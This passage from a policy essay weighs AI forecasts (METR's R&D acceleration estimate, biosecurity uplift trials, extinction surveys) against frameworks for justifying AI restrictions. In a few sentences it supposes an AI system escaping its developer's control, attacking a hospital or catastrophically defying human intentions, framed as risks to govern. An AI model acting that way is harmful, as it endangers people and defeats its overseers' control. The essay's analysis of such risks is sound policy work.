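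Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. An official who learned only that "AI forecasts were too low" might wrongly raise every estimate, including those of real-world effects.

### METR's estimate and the move to 2027

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace all of a leading company's programmers was late 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028 because AI agents had improved at programming faster than the forecasters expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) brought the forecasters' dates forward only slightly and said they felt somewhat more confident.

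Less than three months later they made a much bigger change. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. They also gave a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

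Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made the estimate. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

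On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI's contribution to the research explained most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

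Doubling the overall rate takes far more than doubling each researcher's output. Cotra (2026) gives a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the report.

1. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, so methods must account for all of it. They would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
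2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments does not change, doubling the rate requires four times the work, and tripling it requires nine times.
3. Researchers then use up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. Cotra guesses that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

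Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up from AI at about 12 times. This fits Cotra's figure well, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

METR was measuring the recent past, and even that was hard. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research by then. If a company and an outside evaluator with access to its data can't agree on whether the company has crossed a threshold, officials with less access will find it even harder to predict when it will.

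Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. This was a bad miss for forecasters who had spent years on the subject, but they were right to change their predicted dates when they learned of it.

The new dates depend heavily on evidence that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its estimates of how fast methods were improving. Cotra, Lifland and colleagues, and Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) all took the report as a sign that AI might soon automate AI research, but they were reading the same document, so their agreement does not make that conclusion much more likely to be right. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated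 other trends, several of which came from Anthropic too, and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

### Who would use it

Early in 2024, many people expected AI-made fakes to disrupt the elections due that year in dozens of countries. About 1,500 experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation, including the AI-made kind, as the most serious global risk of the next two years. Some of the predicted misuse did happen. That January, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

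AI-generated content turned out to be a small part of the political misinformation in 2024. Meta reported that it made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Meta had an interest in a low figure and could count only the fakes it caught, but outside researchers also found little. Kapoor and Narayanan found that half of the 78 political uses of AI collected by *Wired* were not meant to deceive anyone. Nobody has shown that AI fakes changed the result of a major election in 2024, though it would be hard to prove that they didn't.

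By 2024 anyone could make a convincing fake voice, as the forecasters had predicted, but this made less difference than they expected. People who wanted to mislead voters could already put a false caption on a real photograph for free, so AI added little. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 had been mistaken in much the same way.

Cyberattacks are the clearest case of people misusing an AI capability once it existed. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and extort money from them. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. These were demonstrated harms, and they occurred before Anthropic had built a model it considered too dangerous to sell widely.

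It is less clear how much the newest models have added to the damage. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in November 2026 that the number of recorded software flaws had passed 100,000 so far that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4%.

The exploited share stayed at 1.4% while the number of recorded flaws doubled, so the number of exploited flaws rose from fewer than 700 in 2025 to more than 1,400 in 2026. These counts are far from a complete measure of harm, because one exploited flaw may affect thousands of hospitals and another a single abandoned website. The 2026 count will also rise as attackers exploit more of the flaws recorded that year. The forecast that AI would find far more flaws was correct, but so far attackers do not seem to have become able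 to exploit a larger share of them.

### Biological risk

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on harm concerns biology. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The respondents estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change in various situations.

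| Situation | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| As above, but AI companies protect models against jailbreaks and the law requires DNA companies to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

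The median estimate is lower for enabling half of all non-experts to make live influenza than for passing a test about laboratory problems, which seems odd because the first would surely be more dangerous. With so few experts, the difference may be noise, but it suggests that the experts picked a moderately higher number for anything alarming without working through each step.

Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts imply that their estimate for 2028 should have risen to 1.5%.

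A later survey did not show such a rise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the same institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to estimate the risk for 2028, after o3 had matched the virologists on the test. The median was again 0.3%. The respondents were not the same and the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, so the two surveys do not strictly contradict each other. But if passing the test had made an epidemic five times as likely, it is strange that a similar group didn't give a higher estimate.

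The later survey accompanied a trial in which the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners do the physical work. Active Site randomly divided 153 beginners into two groups and gave them eight weeks and the necessary materials, but minimal instructions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several AI models from summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless type of virus, all of which are relevant to reconstructing a dangerous virus.

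In the internet-only group, 6.6% of people completed all three tasks. In the group with AI, 5.2% did. Forecasters had predicted something quite different.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virology expert | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the laboratory work but made the least accurate forecasts. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them, so their poor result could also be chance. Overall, forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no detectable difference. RAND's earlier exercise on planning an attack had a similar result.

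The trial is weaker evidence of safety than these percentages suggest. Each group had about 76 people, so about five succeeded without AI and four with it. A trial this small could easily have missed an effect even if AI had doubled the true success rate. By late 2026, the models tested were also more than a year old, and AI had improved a great deal since. The forecasters predicted that the success rate with AI would rise to only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Those figures could be too low, given how often forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores.

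Of the 65 forecasters who saw the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of estimates also became much narrower, which suggests that a good experiment can settle part of a dispute without settling the main question.

No outbreak is known to have resulted from AI's help, but this is weak evidence about whose forecasts were right. By the rule of thumb applied to Fouchier's record of no infections, ruling out a risk of 1.5% a year would take about 200 years without an epidemic. Trials of the separate steps are the only practical way to test such a forecast in time to use it.

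### Extinction

The best-known estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction come from a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts, explaining their reasons and trying to persuade one another.

The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Members of each group also disagreed with one another. Among the AI experts, a quarter said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The participants argued for four months and were offered money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

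AI Impacts, a research project, ran a larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, though people who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that another panel raised their expectations of AI's general impact in the nine months to spring 2026, but we can't infer from this what they thought about extinction.

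The tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, including whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, and AI did it in July 2025. This counts against the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk of extinction, to the extent that they were relying on slow progress. But extinction would take much more than capable AI. Forecasters who were wrong about the Olympiad could still be right that extinction is unlikely if companies keep control of their systems, or if killing everyone would be extremely difficult.

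In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no one can justify any of these numbers. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid from smaller impacts and physics. Neither method works for AI extinction, since nothing similar has happened and there is no accepted theory of how it would happen, so forecasters are left with personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the resulting estimates are too high, because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting.

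That suspicion is reasonable, but they deliberately leave out the reasons estimates might be too low. One is that forecasters have often underestimated the technology.

### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

People normally judge a forecast by the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor think a record could never reveal a habit of exaggerating very small risks. In their example, the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A precise forecaster always states the true probability. A cautious one does the same, except that they say 1% whenever the true probability is below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take before the precise forecaster had a 95% chance of a better average score.

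Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is on the order of a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that the habit is "simply empirically undetectable". Their footnote gives the reasoning, which leaves out some constants. With those included, it goes as follows:

1. The two forecasters differ on only one question in 100, where the true probability is below 1%. On those questions the precise forecaster's average advantage is about 0.0025 on the logarithmic score and 0.000033 on the Brier score. Over all questions it is a hundredth of that, or 0.000025 and 0.00000033.
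2. Luck moves the score on a single question by much more, typically by about 0.5 on the logarithmic score and 0.2 on the Brier score.
3. Averaging over more questions reduces the effect of luck, but only in proportion to the square root of their number. For a 95% chance of coming out ahead, the number of questions each forecaster needs is about 2 × (1.645 × luck ÷ advantage)².
4. This gives about 2 billion questions with the logarithmic score and 2 trillion with the Brier score.

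Narayanan and Kapoor's first figure is therefore about 20 times too low, and their second is roughly right. But both figures depend on the two forecasters answering different questions, in which case most of the luck comes from which questions each forecaster gets and how those turn out. In a tournament, everyone can answer the same questions. The two forecasters then get identical scores on 99% of them, and that luck cancels out.

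| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | About 2 billion | About 2 trillion |
| The same questions | About 110,000 | About 80,000 |
| Those with a true probability below 1% | About 1,100 | About 800 |

Only the questions in the last row help to expose the error, so a tournament made up entirely of such questions would need only about 1,000. That is enough for a simple calibration check. If the cautious forecaster says 1% a thousand times, about ten of those events should happen, but only about five will, because the true probabilities average 0.5%.

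A larger exaggeration takes fewer questions to detect. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to events whose true chance is one in a million, about 300 questions are enough to reveal the error. Almost certainly none of the events will happen, and if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%. But forecasters rarely answer hundreds of questions about events this unlikely. By mid-2023, Metaculus had only 69 AI questions of any probability with clear answers.

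Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because it heavily penalizes forecasters who dismiss something that then happens. If someone thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, their best forecast under this score is the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but 5,000 times the lower one. But 0.5% is also the overall chance of disaster implied by those beliefs, so it is the right number to use when calculating expected deaths.

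Extinction forecasts can't be used to test whether forecasters can tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to check the forecasts. Forecasters could build a record on other rare events, such as bank failures or large earthquakes, and a good record would show that they can tell such risks apart in those fields. It would be much weaker evidence that they can do so for AI, because they could learn from past bank failures and earthquakes but have no past extinctions caused by AI to learn from.

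## How good a forecast must be to justify a restriction

No forecaster's track record can show whether the chance of extinction from AI is nearer 3% or one in a million. A government may still want to restrict AI because of such an estimate, and the people it restricts can fairly ask why they should obey rules based on a guess. How good the forecast must be depends on how severe the restriction is. Requiring a developer to publish its test results takes much less justification than shutting it down.

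### Reasons that the restricted could accept

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor start from a principle of liberal democracy. They hold that a state should not restrict people because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Someone who publishes odds for a horse race owes nobody an explanation, because people can ignore the odds. People can't ignore a ban, so a government that bases one on a forecast must be able to explain the forecast. The argument goes roughly as follows:

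1. A government that restricts people must give them reasons they could accept without already sharing its outlook.
2. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory or a record of good forecasts.
3. Extinction caused by AI has no similar past events and no accepted theory, and nobody has a relevant record of forecasting it.
4. A government therefore cannot justify restricting AI development by citing a probability of extinction.

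Narayanan and Kapoor think explanation matters most when a restriction imposes a heavy and uneven burden. A ban on publishing model weights, for example, would take something valuable from people who may see no reason to believe in the danger. They still want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they would let officials use forecasts of measurable milestones for lower-stakes decisions, such as preparing for economic disruption.

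*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) finds some support for this view in the fight over California's safety bill. It says many scholars opposed the bill because its justification convinced only people who already accepted its premises. Druzin and colleagues quote a complaint from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that the bill would make developers write "speculative fiction about imagined threats".

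Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, objects that the principle would invalidate a huge amount of existing law. That is true if one reasonable dissenter can block a restriction. In the leaded petrol case, four of the nine judges reasonably thought the majority had been too lenient with the EPA. A more plausible version of the principle requires only that others can inspect the reasons and argue with them, even if some remain unconvinced. The EPA's blood studies meet this requirement. A bare percentage from a survey does not, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the percentage under this version, but a government could still rely on the experiments and arguments behind it if they are good.

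The AI Futures Project applies Narayanan and Kapoor's principle to two risks they want governments to take seriously: that AI will entrench discrimination and that it will erode social trust. It argues that reasonable people dispute those forecasts too, and that nobody has a precise model of how trust erodes. The criticism is fair about trust but weaker about discrimination, which has documented victims and is already illegal in many countries.

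A reader of the 2024 essay made a different objection in the comments, that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about something that has never happened. They can't justify that claim by their own standards. Their main argument doesn't need it, though, because it puts the burden of justifying the estimate on whoever wants to restrict freedom.

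Releasing a dangerous model also affects people who can't opt out, which is the harder problem for a principle that rules out restrictions based on controversial forecasts of harm. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant could reasonably reject the owner's belief that it is safe. The principle lets the owner act on that controversial belief and gives the neighbour no protection from it. A presumption in favour of freedom is still sensible when the danger is only a guess, but it weakens as evidence of the danger accumulates, well before everybody agrees.

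Some forecasters also defend numerical probabilities because they make people accountable. An official who puts a risk at 1% can be shown to be wrong more easily than one who calls it "remote". On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February.

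Stating probabilities also limits how far people can consistently change their estimates when new evidence arrives. Suppose someone puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-assisted attack blacking out a whole country this year at 1%. If the blackout happens, their estimate of catastrophe can rise to one in 10,000 at most. If they now put it at 5%, one of their earlier numbers was wrong. This is a good reason for officials to publish probabilities, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are reliable enough to support a ban.

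### How extraordinary the restriction is

In May 2026 Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised the argument that AI is a normal technology and then asked what would follow if it were wrong. Thompson thought that risks unknown even to AI's developers might compel governments to stop companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that month in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They did not say that governments should never do this. They proposed that a restriction needs more justification the more it has of three features:

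- It is precautionary, meaning that it responds to harm people expect and not to harm that has occurred or that someone has demonstrated.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

They place testing before release low on this scale and call chip controls modest. Unlike the table, they don't score measures feature by feature.

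| Measure | Precautionary? | Burdens people not responsible? | Bypasses normal process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure under SB 53 | Yes, but it blocks nothing | Slightly | No |
| Voluntary testing before release | Yes | Slightly | No, if companies can really refuse |
| Chip export controls | Yes | Yes, including civilian buyers | Partly, since BIS need not take comments first |
| A licence for every advanced model | Yes | Yes | No, if a legislature creates it |
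| The June 2026 order against Anthropic | Yes | Yes, including its customers | Yes |

The scale is useful because it separates the forecast from the other things that make a restriction hard to accept. Its second feature fits misuse much better than loss of control. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital is mainly to blame for the attack, but if the developer's own system escapes and attacks the hospital, the developer's position is much closer to that of the chemical plant's owner.

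Kapoor and Narayanan also want supporters of strong measures to say where they would stop, such as at restricting open models, requiring approval for every release, or controlling where researchers may travel. If they can't say, it is reasonable to expect their demands to grow as AI improves. Legislatures sometimes narrow such measures. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime.

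Their alternative is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from any source. Governments could pay people to find and report flaws in hospital software, and companies that make DNA could screen their orders. Security tools that search software for flaws offer a precedent, since they have worked faster than any human for years. Anyone could download them, but they came to be used mainly for defense because defenders put the most money into them and knew their own systems best.

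Resilience is attractive because it doesn't depend on a precise forecast. Screening DNA orders, for example, helps even against a terrorist who has never used AI. But resilience requires many agencies and companies to act together, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this. Someone who expects a dangerous model next month can't rely on hospitals replacing their computers by then. The AI Futures Project adds that defensive AI doesn't help if it is working against the defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded part of this in 2025, writing that some of their proposals, including open model releases, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

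### Acting when nobody knows the odds

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and research could settle whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was such a risk early in 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements then resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also count AI systems catastrophically defying human intentions as a speculative risk, but not nuclear war, because observation is unlikely to settle its odds.

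The AI Futures Project replies that this is not a separate category, because forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the probability of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The project also recalls that in early March 2020, some commentators thought a Covid pandemic was too speculative to worry about because predicting it required assumptions not yet proven.

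Covid is a convenient example, and the project acknowledges that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. It is still right in its main point, that being very unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were safe. Classing a risk as speculative does help a government decide what to do first, because it should pay for research that could settle the matter. Astronomers treated the asteroid YR4 this way, and didn't dismiss it while they were measuring it.

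Tokson goes further and recommends maximin, a rule for choosing when probabilities are unknown. The rule is to take the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, the first option leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the second leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely each outcome is, most people would take the second.

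Sunstein discusses when this is sensible in *We simply do not know*, using three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The chooser cares little about the gains given up by playing safe.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible, or people could justify anything by inventing a disaster.

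Economists have long objected that maximin makes sense only for someone who is infinitely risk-averse. Sunstein answers that this assumes the chooser knows the odds, whereas maximin is for cases where nobody does. He takes more seriously the objection that such cases are rare, since officials can often at least give a range for a risk, such as 1% to 5%. A country following maximin might also spend so much on removing one catastrophic risk of unknown probability that it had nothing left for serious harms that are 90% likely.

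For AI, the second condition is the hardest to meet. Society gives up little by requiring developers to report dangerous incidents, so maximin readily supports that. Halting AI development would mean giving up much more, including new medicines. The worst outcome of a halt may also be terrible. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that research would continue in authoritarian countries. If both options could end in catastrophe, maximin doesn't clearly favour either.

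Tokson also argues that experts can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of three steps: that someone builds an AI far more capable than people, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it then destroys us. There is some evidence on each, including existing systems that misbehave and invasive species that have wiped out native ones. But if each probability could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the product could range from 0.1% to 73%. The more experts can narrow this range, the weaker the case for maximin becomes, because officials can weigh probabilities instead.

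Sunstein is a well-known critic of strong precaution, but he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the danger is catastrophic, its probability is unknown, and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He accepts that some of these measures may prove unnecessary.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that when harm spreads through connected systems, delay can let it grow exponentially, while the cost of acting early grows only linearly. A harm that starts at $1 million and doubles every month passes $1 billion in ten months, by which time a restriction costing $10 million a month would have cost $100 million. They would therefore let regulators act on interim test results rather than wait for the final ones.

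This is a good argument about harms that spread that way, as a pandemic does. AI-written fraud may grow more slowly, and a developer can switch off a model running on its own computers. Delay does the most harm when it leaves a government unable to act at all. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that once a catastrophically dangerous model is in circulation, governments have to control every computer that could run it, which is much harder than controlling the few that can train one.

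*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concludes that limits on AI development should be conservative, since nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. But this reasoning can't determine where to set the limit, because it would support a stricter one at every step. Winter and Bullock also find that regulatory regimes are hard to change once governments have committed to them, so mistaken restrictions can last.

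### Weighing the forecast against the cost

A government that can put rough numbers on these things can use a simple rule. It should restrict if

p × e × H > C

where p is the probability of the harm without the restriction, e is the share of the expected harm that the restriction would prevent, H is the size of the harm and C is what the restriction costs.

Suppose a new model might help someone carry out a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage. The government could limit the model to approved customers for a year. This would cost legitimate users $200 million and prevent half of the expected harm, since some attackers would find other tools. The restriction would break even if the attack had a 4% chance of happening without it, because the expected harm would then be $400 million, and half of that is $200 million.

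| Forecast | Expected harm prevented | Net result of restricting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 million | Loses $150 million |
| 4% | $200 million | Breaks even |
| 10% | $500 million | Gains $300 million |

A forecaster at 1% and one at 10% therefore reach opposite verdicts, though both think an attack unlikely. If an official averages the two forecasts, the verdict depends on which average the official chooses. The ordinary average is 5.5%, which favours the restriction. The geometric average, which many people prefer for combining probabilities, is about 3.2%, which doesn't.

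It is often more productive to change the restriction than to argue about the forecast.

| Restriction | Cost | Breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| Approved customers only, for a year | $200 million | 4% |
| A filter that prevents as much harm but blocks far fewer legitimate uses | $40 million | 0.8% |
| Approved customers only, lifted after three months if a test clears the model | $50 million if cleared, $200 million if not | About 1% |
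| A test before release, with the year's limit only if the model fails | $10 million, plus $200 million if it fails | About 0.2% |

The last two rows assume a perfect test, which nobody has. Suppose instead that the test never raises a false alarm but misses half of the dangerous models. It is still worth $10 million to the forecaster who puts the risk at 1% and would otherwise release the model unrestricted. It is worth nothing to the forecaster at 10%, because a clean result would lower that forecast only to about 5%. That is still above the 4% threshold for restriction, so this forecaster would restrict the model whatever the test found. This may be one reason worried people are often unimpressed when a developer announces that a model has passed its tests.

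Winter and Bullock base their whole strategy on measures that produce information. For now, they would avoid heavy regulation and have governments hire experts, collect information from developers and prepare flexible legal powers. They think the stakes are so large that almost any amount of public money would be well spent on this, even on a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. That is also an argument from a small chance of an enormous effect. But the measures use taxpayers' money and leave developers nearly as free as before, so the objection from public justification has much less force against them. The strategy's weakness is that someone may publish a dangerous model before the government is ready, and the preparation would then be wasted.

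Sunstein shows that the rule can decide some cases even when the numbers are very rough. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should adopt it, even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits lie. By the same reasoning, it would be a mistake to ban a technology that would do $500 million of damage and bring at least $600 million in benefits.

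#### When to restrict a capability

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, propose a similar test for misuse that multiplies two ratios. The first is the harm from misuse divided by the value of legitimate use. The second is the percentage of the harm that a restriction prevents divided by the percentage of legitimate value that it destroys. If the product is greater than one, the restriction does more good than harm.

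Suppose legitimate users of the model in the example get $2 billion a year from it. At a 10% forecast the expected harm is $1 billion, so the first ratio is 0.5. Limiting the model to approved customers prevents 50% of the harm and destroys 10% of the value, so the second ratio is 5 and the product is 2.5. At a 1% forecast the product falls to 0.25. The filter also prevents 50% of the harm but destroys only 2% of the value, so its product is 1.25 even at a 1% forecast.

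Anderljung and Hazell expect restrictions on capabilities to block legitimate uses along with harmful ones, because a developer usually can't tell them apart. They think such restrictions are more likely to be warranted if later measures such as policing would not be enough, the harm is large, and there is a targeted way to intervene. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in a drug-discovery program so that it looked for poisons. Running on an old laptop, it listed over 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours. Anderljung and Hazell would put such programs behind an online service that filters out the most toxic results, with an approval process for researchers who need them. They are more doubtful about stopping a chatbot from writing fraudulent emails, because these look much like marketing emails.

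The June 2026 order meets these conditions poorly. It cut off every foreign user and, in practice, every American user too, but Anthropic eventually fixed the problem with a filter against one technique.

#### What the rule leaves out

Estimates of e are often as uncertain as estimates of p. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that officials may not even know whether a restriction helps or hurts, so e could be negative. The value of e also depends on the market. If rivals sell an equally capable model, e in the example might fall from 50% to 10%, which would raise the break-even probability from 4% to 20%.

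Forecasters also often don't say whether p is the probability of harm with or without the restriction. The rule uses the probability without it. Another reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that if everyone expects governments to deflect an asteroid, the forecast chance of an impact is close to zero, but it would be foolish to cancel the mission for that reason. For AI, the probability without the restriction is hard to define because developers already make their systems more controllable to sell them.

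If H is large enough, the rule justifies almost any restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. Some people treat extinction as an almost infinite loss because it would prevent all future lives. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits of AI might be infinite too, in which case the rule gives no answer.

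The rule also adds up dollars regardless of who gains or loses them. A $200 million loss might mean a bad quarter for one large company or put 40 small ones out of business, while the people whose hospital records the model endangers may get nothing from its sale. Some harms are also hard to put in dollars. Judge Warren weighed one magazine's freedom to publish against nuclear war, a comparison no magazine could win. Rights exist partly to keep officials from making that calculation in every case. Finally, the rule doesn't specify who chooses between 1% and 10%, and in the example that choice determines the result.

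### Conditions for acting on a disputed forecast

If the forecast can't be settled, a government can still meet conditions that make acting on it easier to defend.

A forecast should state the causal path from the model to the harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, under which a risk counts only if the company can identify such a path and simulate a scenario along it. A stated path lets critics challenge each step, as Lipsitch and Inglesby challenged Fouchier's estimate factor by factor. But requiring one excludes dangers that nobody can yet describe. The same evaluation notes that the company left out loss of control without explaining why. Requiring a stated path is therefore fair for a ban but too strict for a duty to test, since people discover the path by testing.

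Independent forecasters are hard to find. If, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, AI research and forecasting both attract people inclined to expect disaster, a larger panel would have the same bias. They would trust forecasting specialists over AI experts, but superforecasters have since done worse than the experts at predicting AI's progress. A government would do better to pick people who disagree, give them the same evidence and publish the whole range of their answers. It should also avoid relying on several groups that have all read the same company's report.

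The marginal risk condition would probably have made the most difference in June, when Anthropic found that weaker models could do what had alarmed officials. But if ten companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change almost nothing. Regulators can close this loophole by assessing all models of that ability together and applying the same rule to each.

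Setting triggers in advance makes it harder for officials to invent a standard to use against a company they dislike. Kolt and colleagues see advantages in open-ended standards, because nobody can foresee every way AI might go wrong. Anderljung and Hazell add that some secrecy helps enforcement, as with speed cameras. These concerns are compatible with a published rule. Drivers know the speed limit and the fine even if they don't know where the cameras are, but under the White House framework the limit is secret too.

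An expiry date is a good answer to the stickiness that Winter and Bullock describe, because the government must justify continuing the restriction, rather than the company having to justify ending it. It works only if renewal requires fresh evidence. An absence of harm isn't enough, since the restriction may or may not be the reason for it. Expiry helps less with open models, because once a ban on publishing the weights lapses and the developer publishes them, reinstating the ban is useless.

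Letting a company reply before it is restricted improves the forecast and is fairer to the company. Harvard Law Review describes the June order as a "secret letter issued without warning". If officials had shown Anthropic the evidence first, they could have learned within days that other models reproduced the result. Those exposed to the danger, such as hospitals, should also be able to reply, because a hearing with only the developer and the government is likely to overlook their interests.

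### Whether procedure can make up for a weak forecast

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers a similar problem about values. Nobody can prove which values AI systems should follow, so some people want to give everyone affected a say, hoping that a political justification can replace the missing theoretical one.

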